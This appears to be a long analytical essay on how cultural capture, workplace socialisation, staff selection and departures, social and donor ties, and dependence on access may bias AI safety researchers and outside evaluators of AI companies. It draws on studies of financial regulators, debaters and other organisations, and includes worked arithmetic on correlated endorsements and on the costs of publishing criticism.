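Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural capture among regulators*, reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms. They reduced these to five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Two of these closely resemble Kwak's identity and relationships, but status isn't one of the five. They define cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour towards those of the firms they regulate and push other viewpoints aside.

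The review proposes 33 behavioural indicators for studying the five concepts. Indicators like these could make claims of capture much easier to check. For instance, an investigator could count how often an official met outsiders without guessing at her motives, though the count couldn't show that those contacts caused her opinions.

An earlier Dutch survey tried to measure identity directly. *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) analysed anonymous answers from 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank, which checks the health of financial institutions, and at the authority that polices their conduct. The supervisors rated how much they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". They also answered questions about how strongly they identified with being a supervisor and how their boss would rate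 their work.

On average they had spent 4.9 years in the financial sector before becoming supervisors. Those who had spent longer there identified with it somewhat more, and those who identified with it more reported slightly worse performance. In standardised terms, where 1 means that a difference of one standard deviation in one measure goes with a difference of one standard deviation in the other, the first link was 0.18 and the second −0.17. Multiplying them gives the effect of industry experience that runs through identification:

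0.18 × (−0.17) ≈ −0.03

An extra 6.4 years in finance (one standard deviation) was associated with a tiny drop in performance, about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale.

A strong professional identity seemed to protect supervisors. Those who felt closer to finance reported worse performance only if they identified weakly with their profession. Veltrop and de Haan recommend building up this identity through training and professional associations, which they consider more realistic than keeping supervisors away from bankers. This fits the experiment with auditors in which bias vanished once people belonged to groups with strong norms.

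However, the negative link between identifying with finance and performance is fragile. The raw correlation was only −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The link appears only after adjusting for professional identity, because supervisors who identified with finance also tended to identify with their own profession, and those who identified with their profession tended to perform better.

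Everyone also answered the survey only once, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. A supervisor who is struggling at work may look back fondly on her old industry. Veltrop and de Haan point out that years spent in finance are at least a matter of fact and came before the survey. But people who like finance probably stay in it longer and would identify with it anyway.

The performance measure is a bigger problem. The questions covered things like completing assigned duties, but not leniency toward banks. If a whole agency had become too lenient, a lenient supervisor would expect her boss to be pleased with her.

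The survey's result on time spent in the supervising job itself is more relevant to AI insiders. In Veltrop and de Haan's regression, longer-serving supervisors identified slightly more with the financial sector, with a statistically significant coefficient of 0.14, although Veltrop and de Haan say they found no effect. The work may gradually draw people toward the industry, or those who dislike the industry may leave.

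### A safety researcher at an AI company

All this evidence comes from laboratory experiments and financial regulators, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy. Suppose a researcher joins a company to test its models for dangerous abilities. After a year, she says "we" when talking about the company. When an outside group publishes a report criticising its latest model, she finds herself reading it for mistakes, as she might read an attack on a friend. She may well find some, but she is less likely to look as hard for mistakes in the company's reply.

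Then a colleague who led the training of the company's best model tells her that one of her tests is unrealistic. He could be right, since he knows the model better than almost anyone. But being good at building models doesn't make him good at predicting how criminals will use them. If she can't settle the question herself, she may defer to him because of his reputation.

She also has lunch most days with the team whose launch depends on her results, but she will never meet most of the people a dangerous model might harm. Social pressure might lead her to soften a sentence in her report even if she hasn't changed her mind.

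The analogy with bank regulators weakens in several places. It is worrying if an examiner tells a banker "I'm one of you", because the public pays the examiner to be an outsider. The AI safety researcher really is an insider, so her saying "we" is very weak evidence of capture.

She probably also shared the company's stated mission before she arrived, which makes her more like a recruit to the EPA than a typical bank regulator. If her colleagues care about safety, feeling that she belongs could make her stricter, since they would think less of her for passing a dangerous model.

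But a shared mission can also hide a conflict. Kwak told ProMarket that most banking regulators before the crisis saw their mission as consistent with the banks' and so felt they were all working together. In his chapter he observes that a regulator who thinks banks harm their customers will feel uneasy about siding with the banks, while one who thinks free markets help everybody can do it with a clear conscience. Similarly, a researcher who believes the world is safer when her company does well can approve a risky launch without feeling any inner conflict to warn her.

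Status is the least predictable of the three. A well-known safety researcher may be among the most admired people in the company, and the charity experiment suggests that others would then copy her. A new hire is in a much weaker position on a small safety team at a company that mostly celebrates product launches. Even the admired researcher might owe some of her standing to the company, which would give her a reason not to fall out with it.

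The theory fits the staff of government testing institutes better because, like bank examiners, they are meant to be outsiders. Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when officials resemble the industry's people and know them socially, when the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, and when the questions are technical. The last two conditions describe AI at least as well as they described finance in 2005, but we can't learn from the theory how many friends the two sides share. Kwak thought technology in general was susceptible, but noted that technology firms often face opponents strong enough to argue back, as telecoms companies did over net neutrality.

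### The objection that culture explains everything

A critic can say that a safety researcher who approves a model has absorbed her colleagues' views, and that one who blocks it was protected by her professional identity. Because the theory of cultural capture fits both results, it can't be used to predict which will occur. *The limits of regulatory capture* (Heims, 2025), a study of how British regulators handled the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, makes the related argument that people invoke capture too easily to explain regulatory failure.

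Another difficulty is that people have always had groups, heroes and friends, so these can't explain on their own why American regulators became so friendly to banks in the two decades before the crisis. Kwak replies that financial products had also become harder to understand, the industry was spending more on lobbying, and bankers' pay had risen far above officials' pay. He also points to ordinary politics, since presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who already favoured deregulation. He claims only that cultural capture probably contributed to the shift.

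He also concedes much of the main objection. He writes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs, and social pressure mostly strengthens beliefs that already have plausible arguments behind them. But he thinks ignoring the problem for that reason would be a mistake. An agency that guards only against bribery leaves every other kind of influence unchecked. That might turn out to be the best policy, but officials should then choose it deliberately.

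This argument supports taking precautions but gives little reason to accuse any particular person. A company can ask outsiders to check its safety reports without deciding that its own researchers are biased. For regulators, Kwak suggests hiring people from more varied backgrounds, appointing devil's advocates inside agencies and having outside academics review the evidence, though he doesn't expect academic criticism to be enough. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Jackson Hole conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Donald Kohn, then a Fed governor, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers both criticised him strongly, and the Fed didn't change its policy.

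## How employees' beliefs change after joining an organization

If an AI company's safety staff sound more confident in its plans each year, working there may have changed their minds, or the people with doubts may have left or never applied.

### How organisations bring in newcomers

Organizational socialization is the process by which newcomers learn how to behave, and often what to think, in a new job. *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977) describes the tactics organizations use to socialize newcomers, sometimes unintentionally. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a research summary for child welfare agencies, sorts these tactics along six dimensions. The examples below are hypothetical and involve a new safety researcher at an AI company.

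| Tactic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Newcomers go through it together or alone | She starts with 30 other recruits, or by herself |
| Formal or informal | They train apart from experienced staff, or learn on the job | She attends two weeks of classes, or runs a test on her first day |
| Sequential or random | The steps come in a set order or in any order | She watches a launch review before joining one, or just joins one |
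| Fixed or variable | They know how long each stage will last, or they don't | She knows when she will get her own project, or has to wait and see |
| Serial or disjunctive | Someone who has done the job guides them, or nobody does | She has a mentor, or is the first person in the role |
| Investiture or divestiture | The organisation affirms who they already are, or tries to change it | Colleagues welcome her worries about AI, or tease her out of them |

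Having a mentor could strongly affect whether a new researcher is captured. The mentor will teach her how to run the tests, and also which objections colleagues take seriously and which they dismiss. A researcher who is the first in her role has to work this out for herself, and she may raise objections that a mentor would have advised her to drop.

Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Those whose employers used more structured socialisation tactics identified more with the organisation, felt less stress and were less inclined to quit. They also made fewer attempts to change how their jobs were done, which is a concern for people who join an AI company in order to change it.

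The study relied on the graduates' self-reports and didn't randomly assign them to employers. People who like structure may choose structured employers and would have fitted in anyway. The graduates were also starting ordinary business careers, so the study doesn't show whether people who arrive with a strong sense of mission would resist their employer's influence.

### Saying it and believing it

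A newcomer who repeats her colleagues' opinions may not hold them. *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguishes the three ways of accepting influence named in its title. A safety researcher who defends the launch of a model that worried her a month ago could be accepting influence in any of these ways.

An employee at an AI company might defend a model launch out of compliance, identification or internalization. If it is compliance, she defends the launch because her manager is listening and she wants a good review, but she tells an old friend something different. If it is identification, she defends it because her teammates do and she values being one of them. She means what she says, but her belief depends on the relationship and would probably fade if she moved elsewhere. If it is internalization, the case for the launch fits values she already held. She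 might believe, for example, that outside researchers can make models safer only if they can use them. She would still defend the launch after leaving the company.

Kelman tested the distinction in 1954 on first-year students at a historically Black college, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. The students heard a recorded interview in which the speaker argued that some Black colleges should stay all-Black even if segregation ended. Depending on the group, the speaker was a foundation president who supposedly controlled money their college needed, a student leader, or an expert on the subject.

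Kelman then asked for the students' opinions three times. They put their names on the first questionnaire and expected the speaker to see it. The second and third were anonymous, and they filled in the third at least a week later in a different setting. Students who had heard the foundation president tended to agree with him only when they thought he would read their answers. Those who had heard the student leader also agreed on the second questionnaire, but not on the third, when they were no longer thinking about him. Those who had heard the expert still agreed on the third.

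Researchers could compare what AI insiders say in public, in an anonymous survey and a year after leaving. Agreement that lasted through all three would be hard to explain by fear or loyalty. Even so, it might not be legitimate updating. The students believed the expert partly because of his credentials, and experts can be wrong.

A job also lasts much longer than a recorded interview. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) explains that he first developed the model for persuasive messages and later applied it to long-term relationships. A researcher might at first go along with a policy to please her manager and, over several years, come to believe in it.

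### Attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in the 1980s that the people in an organisation determine how it behaves. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe his account as a cycle. An organisation attracts people who resemble its current members, hires the applicants who are most like them, and loses those who don't fit. Over time its members become more alike, even if no individual member changes.

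Suppose an AI company hires 100 people. Fifty of them think there is a 10% chance that its safety plan is adequate, and the other fifty think there is a 50% chance, so the average is 30%. Then 40 of the doubters leave. The average among the remaining 60 is

(10 × 10% + 50 × 50%) / 60 ≈ 43%

An outsider who surveyed the staff before and after would see confidence rise by 13 percentage points, though nobody had changed their mind.

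With a record of what each person believed on arrival, it is possible to split the rise into two parts:

rise in average = (stayers' average now − stayers' average on arrival) + (stayers' average on arrival − all recruits' average on arrival)

In the example this is (43 − 43) + (43 − 30), so departures account for the whole rise. If the stayers' average had instead climbed to 50%, the total rise would have been 20 points, with 7 from people changing their minds and 13 from departures. AI companies could collect the necessary records cheaply by asking every recruit a few questions in their first week and keeping the answers even of those who later leave.

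Departures like these can do harm even if nobody has been captured. Doubters made up half the original staff but only a sixth of those who remain. On average, a six-person meeting about a launch would once have included three doubters and would now include one.

The evidence for Schneider's cycle is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?* reports a test of the attraction stage in which participants received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in the other needs measured. However, the theory is mainly about personality. Opinions about AI risk probably have a stronger effect on where people choose to work, because someone who thinks a company may cause a catastrophe has an obvious reason not to apply there.

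Anthropic's history looks like the cycle, in that people who didn't fit at OpenAI left and built a company that attracted others like them. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community.

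Since then Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees. Former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture, while a spokesperson said the company remains true to its original vision. If newer recruits care less about safety than early ones did, hiring alone could have changed the culture.

### Evidence that people do change

To show that a role changes beliefs, researchers need to study people who didn't choose the role. In competitive debating, organisers randomly assign people to argue for or against a motion. For *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) ran field experiments at international debating competitions with experienced debaters who badly wanted to win.

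The debaters learned their side shortly before each debate. Schwardmann and colleagues asked them factual questions related to the motion and rewarded accurate answers. Their answers leaned toward facts that helped their own side, and they were more confident in their side's position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it remained after debaters had heard an hour of arguments from both sides, and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

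Schwardmann and colleagues also reported a shift in attitudes in an earlier version of the paper. The published abstract mentions only factual beliefs and confidence, so those findings are safer to rely on.

The volunteers in the motorcycle lawsuit, described earlier, became biased when they read the evidence already knowing which side they were on. Debaters must also convince other people, which makes their position closer to that of a safety researcher who has to explain a launch to journalists. She presumably had more choice than a debater about which side to defend, but she may have to defend it for years, while a debater may switch sides the same day. A company could reduce the risk of bias by having someone other than its evaluators defend its launches in public.

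In 1951 the psychologist Seymour Lieberman surveyed about 2,400 workers at an American appliance manufacturer. Over the following year, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards. The two groups had held similar opinions beforehand, but when Lieberman surveyed them again, the foremen had become more favourable to management and the stewards more favourable to the union. The company later moved eight of the foremen back to the shop floor, and their opinions largely reverted.

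The reversal makes the change look more like Kelman's identification than like learning. A foreman probably does learn something about the problems managers face, but he wouldn't forget it on being demoted. This is weaker evidence than the debating experiment, though, because the groups were tiny and the company chose its foremen.

Good evidence from organisations with a strong mission is scarcer. The best may come from Teach For America, a nonprofit that places graduates in schools in poor areas for two years. The political scientists Cecilia Mo and Katharine Conn surveyed more than 32,000 of its applicants, including many it had rejected. Teach For America selected applicants using a scoring system with a cutoff, so those just above the cutoff closely resembled those just below it. Mo and Conn found that taking part made people more likely to blame poverty on an unfair system and less likely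 to blame poor people.

This is strong evidence that joining such an organisation can change a person's beliefs, but it doesn't show why. The teachers may have learned from what they saw in their classrooms or absorbed their colleagues' opinions, and the comparison with rejected applicants would look the same either way. The same problem arises when an AI researcher becomes more relaxed about a model after a year of testing it.

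### What Anthropic's staff expect from AI

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared its employees' expectations of AI with those of the American public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current work by then.

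The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. According to Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the research, people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers concluded that the groups differed in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market.

That is plausible, because Anthropic's staff use AI far more than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Someone who sees this every day has good reason to expect rapid progress, and may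 well be right.

However, the surveys can't confirm this explanation because of how they were designed. According to Park, the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from a volunteer online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its own staff, received 1,334 replies from all departments, and didn't weight them. Both surveys took place in August 2026.

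Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Staff had no such option but could skip questions. Counting the "don't know" answers as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have lowered the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34% and widened the gap, so the difference in answer options doesn't explain the gap.

Each survey polled Anthropic's staff at a single point in time, so it can't show whether their beliefs changed after they joined. People who already expected rapid progress were more likely to apply, and those who thought AI was overhyped probably went elsewhere. Staff also own shares that could become more valuable if AI advances quickly. Any mixture of selection, experience and self-interest could produce the 91% figure.

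EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) gives an investor's estimate that half of Anthropic's employees had worked there for less than about nine months. If this rough estimate is right, many survey respondents had had little time to change their beliefs after joining, which points toward selection. But AI improved quickly over those months, and a new employee with access to the best models could have learned a lot in a few weeks.

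Asking candidates the same questions when they apply and a year later would help settle whether joining the company changes their beliefs, especially if the company also followed people who turned down its offers. Anthropic can do this kind of research. Wilmers and colleagues tracked the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

Even then, the results would be weak evidence of what employees think about safety. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could also think the company is reckless, perhaps for that very reason. A survey about capture would need a question about whether staff trust the safety plan.

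### Departures of safety staff

Safety researchers have been leaving frontier companies since 2024, sometimes very publicly. In May that year, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped lead the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. Kokotajlo told Fortune that by August, about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term AI safety at OpenAI had left.

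Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his farewell letter, he said he had repeatedly seen, including in himself, how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions".

Socialization does not always change employees' beliefs, and some still disagree with their organization's leaders after years inside it. Jan Leike spent more than three years at OpenAI, with colleagues he admired and equity in a fast-growing company, and still disagreed with its leaders.

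But each resignation also removed a critic from OpenAI. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, OpenAI lost an even larger share of its long-term safety researchers than the imaginary company above did of its recruits. The remaining staff may have become more comfortable with OpenAI's plans on average without any of them changing their minds. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", which is close to what Schneider meant by attrition.

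Not everyone who left was a dissenter, and people also change jobs for money or because they are tired. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, said a lack of support for that work at OpenAI was not why he left.

Many leavers stayed in the industry. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research at OpenAI on how models should respond to distressed users, joined it in early 2026. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike, founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Lilian Weng, a vice president responsible for safety, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler went into research, policy or nonprofit work outside the AI companies. Including Schulman, Sharma and Coxon, five of twelve prominent leavers went straight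 to another AI company or started one. The proportion could be quite different among less famous staff.

Those five moves complicate the idea that companies filter out dissent. Leike's departure made OpenAI's staff less critical on average, but it gave Anthropic a senior researcher who had just resigned over safety. All five evidently still thought working at an AI company was worthwhile, though, so people who had come to doubt that altogether were more likely to end up outside the industry.

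Some critics stay. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger doesn't believe the problem is solved, whatever other effects Anthropic's shares and culture have had on him. A junior employee might find it much harder to say so, which makes his candour a poor guide to how many colleagues privately agree.

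New colleagues and audiences can also change what former insiders believe. Adler, who now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". That fear may be well founded, but someone who spends a year arguing in public that AI companies are dangerous is doing much the same thing as the debaters, and may later remember having stronger doubts than they really had at the time. Emails and memos written before the resignation are better evidence of what an insider believed than an interview given afterwards.

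## Social and charitable ties between AI companies and the safety community

Safety researchers who change employers often keep many of the same friends. Someone who publicly criticises Anthropic may be criticising former colleagues, possible future employers and people who could soon be donors.

### A shared background in effective altruism

Many of these people met through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) describes it as a social and ideological movement as well as a charitable one. Anthropic's links to the movement are the best documented. Two of its co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have publicly pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. A third, Ben Mann, explained in a 2019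 blog post why he had come to identify as an effective altruist. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have since distanced themselves from the movement.

Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so the figure is better evidence of where the company recruits than of what most of its staff believe.

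Holden Karnofsky has worked in almost every part of this network. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that has funded work on AI risk since 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He then wrote about voluntary safety commitments while at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, according to the Berkman Klein Center profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

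Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes his work on company safety frameworks. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea behind them. He began advising Anthropic on its framework about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the revision released in February 2026. He is married to Daniela Amodei, which he disclosed when he argued for such policies in 2023. He had also run a leading funder of the people who study these frameworks. Few people knew the subject as well, which is a good reason to hire him and also a sign of how small the field is.

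Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from it.

Members of the network also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Its first five trustees included the founder of the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, and the interim head of Effective Ventures US, which housed effective altruist projects. The other three ran the RAND Corporation and two global health organisations. A commenter under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* was surprised to see "the Open Philanthropy network taking all of the powerful roles".

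Even some of the reporting on these ties comes from inside the network. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

### Trust and the price of criticism

An outside researcher with a friend at an AI company can find out that a worrying test result came from a bug, or that nobody there trusts a reassuring one. Without such a friend, she would have to rely on what the company chose to publish.

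But trust can also take the place of evidence. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about Anthropic's safety framework, the company's employees had described it as an explicit commitment and urged the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. The 2026 revision then dropped what many readers had taken for a promise to pause alone if necessary. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for changes, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding. The employees may well have believed what they said, but they couldn't bind the company, and hearing it from many of them added little evidence if they had all got it from the same source.

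Close ties also make criticism riskier for the critic. Suppose a reviewer at a nonprofit finds a serious flaw in a company's safety report. If her former housemate wrote the report, and she might want a job or a grant from people who like the company, publishing could harm both the relationship and her career. An outside reviewer would have much less to lose, but might also have missed the flaw.

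Many people criticize AI companies despite the personal consequences. When Anthropic revised its framework, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was abandoning many previous commitments, and asked how far it had broken its promises. By November 2026, some safety researchers had openly broken with the company. Ties clearly don't silence everyone, but nobody can count the criticisms that people decided not to publish.

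### Ten endorsements and one source

Suppose ten respected researchers endorse a company's new safety plan. A reader starts out thinking the plan is as likely to be sound as unsound. She also thinks that a competent reviewer would endorse a sound plan 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. Each separate endorsement therefore doubles the odds that the plan is sound:

odds after = odds before × 2^k

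Here k is the number of people who judged the plan for themselves. Suppose some or all of the ten never studied it and endorsed it because an employee they trust told them it was sound. If she is as good a judge as they are, her view counts once, however many people repeat it.

| How the ten reached their view | Separate judgments (k) | Odds that the plan is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
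| Each studied the plan alone | 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Two studied it and eight relied on the employee | 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| All ten relied on the employee | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| All ten relied on her, and she would have vouched for any plan | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A reader who counts the ten names without knowing about the employee will be almost certain of something she should consider only about 67% likely, even though none of the ten has lied to her. Their trust suggests that the employee is reliable, so the true figure may be somewhat higher, but the plan has still been examined only once.

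Opinions can overlap in subtler ways, because people who read the same blogs and learned from the same mentors tend to make the same mistakes. If n people estimate a risk, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent opinions, and a hundred are worth just under 2. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI safety researchers, but Transformer observes that many of the organisations monitoring Anthropic are staffed by people who share a worldview with many of its employees. The same arithmetic applies if ten of the company's critics condemn a policy after reading the same angry summary. In either case, it helps to ask what each person examined for themselves.

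### Donations from Anthropic's staff

These ties may soon involve a great deal of money. The company matches staff donations of shares, and since its IPO the staff have had far more to give. Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, far less than the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged. He also cites an estimate that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

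Much of this money may go to malaria nets or animal welfare, and some may never be donated. But if 1% of the co-founders' pledge went to AI safety groups, that would be about $1.1 billion, a seventh of what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes.

Karnofsky raised the problem when explaining why Anthropic wasn't yet committing to outside review of its risk reports except at a very high level of capability. The company wanted reviewers with no connection that could even look like a conflict of interest. He thought they might be hard to find, because many of its employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. He also didn't expect government agencies to want to judge individual companies in public. Still, he thought credible candidates existed, and an outside review of the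 current risk report was already under way.

Anthropic might also make large donations to nonprofits itself, through a public benefit fund that it will wholly own. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board, according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). A safety group that took the foundation's grants would have much the same difficulty criticising OpenAI.

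### Which groups accept the money

METR has become stricter over time about donations from people at AI companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated appeal for donations, Barnes said METR would take gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter than that. According to its website, METR now accepts no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it discloses.

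This independence makes it harder for METR to fund the staff it needs. Barnes explained that METR has to hire people who could work at the frontier companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. The companies' soaring pay makes such people expensive, and METR has now turned away many of the donors most likely to understand why it needs to hire them.

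Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists paid or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic in *Support us*. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI uses to compare models. The group discloses research sponsorship and asks for full editorial independence over what it publishes. It also invests some of its funds in AI and chip companies, so it gains financially if the industry it measures does well. Its rationale is that these investments will give it more money when its work matters most.

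Epoch AI depends far more on the grantmaker Coefficient Giving than on any AI company. Coefficient Giving has given it nearly $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $48 million makes up about 95% of the total from large donations whose size Epoch AI discloses. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, also gave $600,000 in January 2025.

Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses money from frontier developers and, for now, personal donations from their employees. The AI Now Institute, a research group outside effective altruism that often criticizes the industry, has refused all corporate donations since mid-2022, according to the Longterm Wiki. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from employees of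 frontier companies.

### What donors might favour

Critics expect the money to go to groups that suit Anthropic. Transformer quotes a commenter who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer expects little of the money to reach MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and more to reach groups whose evaluations and alignment research make Anthropic look responsible. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't establish that motive, because a funder might also turn down a protest group if it thinks protests don't work.

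The donations could shift the balance of opinion in the field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose there are ten safety groups with 20 staff each, and five of them want a pause in AI development. If donors triple the size of the other five, the share of staff at groups that want a pause falls from 50% to 25%. The groups that grew might be honest and have held the same views for years.

Defenders can point out that these donors cared about doing good long before they were rich. Dario Amodei wrote about his charitable donations for GiveWell's blog in 2010, more than a decade before Anthropic existed. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalls that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he mostly trusts Anthropic's staff to honour their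 pledges, and would be very enthusiastic if they spent the money on improving their own industry, which they know more about than global poverty.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the giving is a public relations exercise, but it is less help in predicting who will receive the money. A donor could have worried about AI for fifteen years and still prefer, among several groups that share the worry, the one that thinks his company is part of the solution. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged a related problem, which is that it holds a concentrated share of the field's funding. It has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, but new donors won't do that if they simply give their money to Coefficient Giving.

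The better defence of these social ties is that reviewers need expertise they share with the companies. Someone who has never trained a model may not notice when a company has tested the wrong thing, and most people who have trained one know somebody at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A rule that excluded everyone with friends in the industry would exclude most of the competent reviewers. METR's policy deals with financial ties, which are the easiest to control because an organisation can refuse money without asking its staff to give up their friends.

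### Measuring the effect

No published study appears to have measured whether these ties soften criticism of AI companies. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the one with auditors, giving safety reviewers the same risk report but telling half that it came from Anthropic and half that it came from a company where they knew nobody. If reviewers with friends at Anthropic were more lenient only when they were told the report was Anthropic's, friendship would be a likely reason, though they might also have good grounds for trusting Anthropic more.

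Researchers could also test whether donations make safety groups less critical. Because Anthropic's shares are locked up, researchers have time to start scoring how critical each group's reports are before most of the money arrives. They could then compare groups that accept the money with groups, like METR, that don't. Donors may choose groups that were already becoming less critical, so the scores would need to go back several years.

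The nearest thing to direct evidence so far is an admission in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR had taken no money from any of them, but it says in the report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected some of its judgment calls. For example, it set a relatively high bar for challenging the companies' redactions.

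## Dependence on access

METR can refuse a company's money, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives it access. Access dependence means needing continued cooperation from the institution one reports on, evaluates or oversees. Political reporters and stock analysts have the same problem, and researchers have studied them for much longer than they have studied AI evaluators.

### Why nobody needs to make a threat

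An AI company gives an evaluator access to a model, the evaluator publishes a report, and the company decides whether to give it access again. The company doesn't have to threaten anything, because the evaluator can infer that it might lose access if its report is embarrassing.

An evaluator who wants to do the most good should publish a criticism when

value of publishing now > value of being invited back × added chance of losing the invitation

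Being invited back is worth more than one visit, because each visit may lead to another. If a visit is worth v and the chance that another follows is q, the invitation is worth v / (1 − q). For example, if each visit produces 10 points of public benefit and there is a 90% chance of another, the invitation is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 points. These figures and the others below are invented.

| Criticism | Value now | Added chance of losing the invitation | Expected cost | Worth publishing? |
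|---|---|---|---|---|
| An awkward sentence | 1 | 2% | 2 | No |
| A serious flaw, tolerant company | 15 | 10% | 10 | Yes |
| A serious flaw, touchy company | 15 | 20% | 20 | No |
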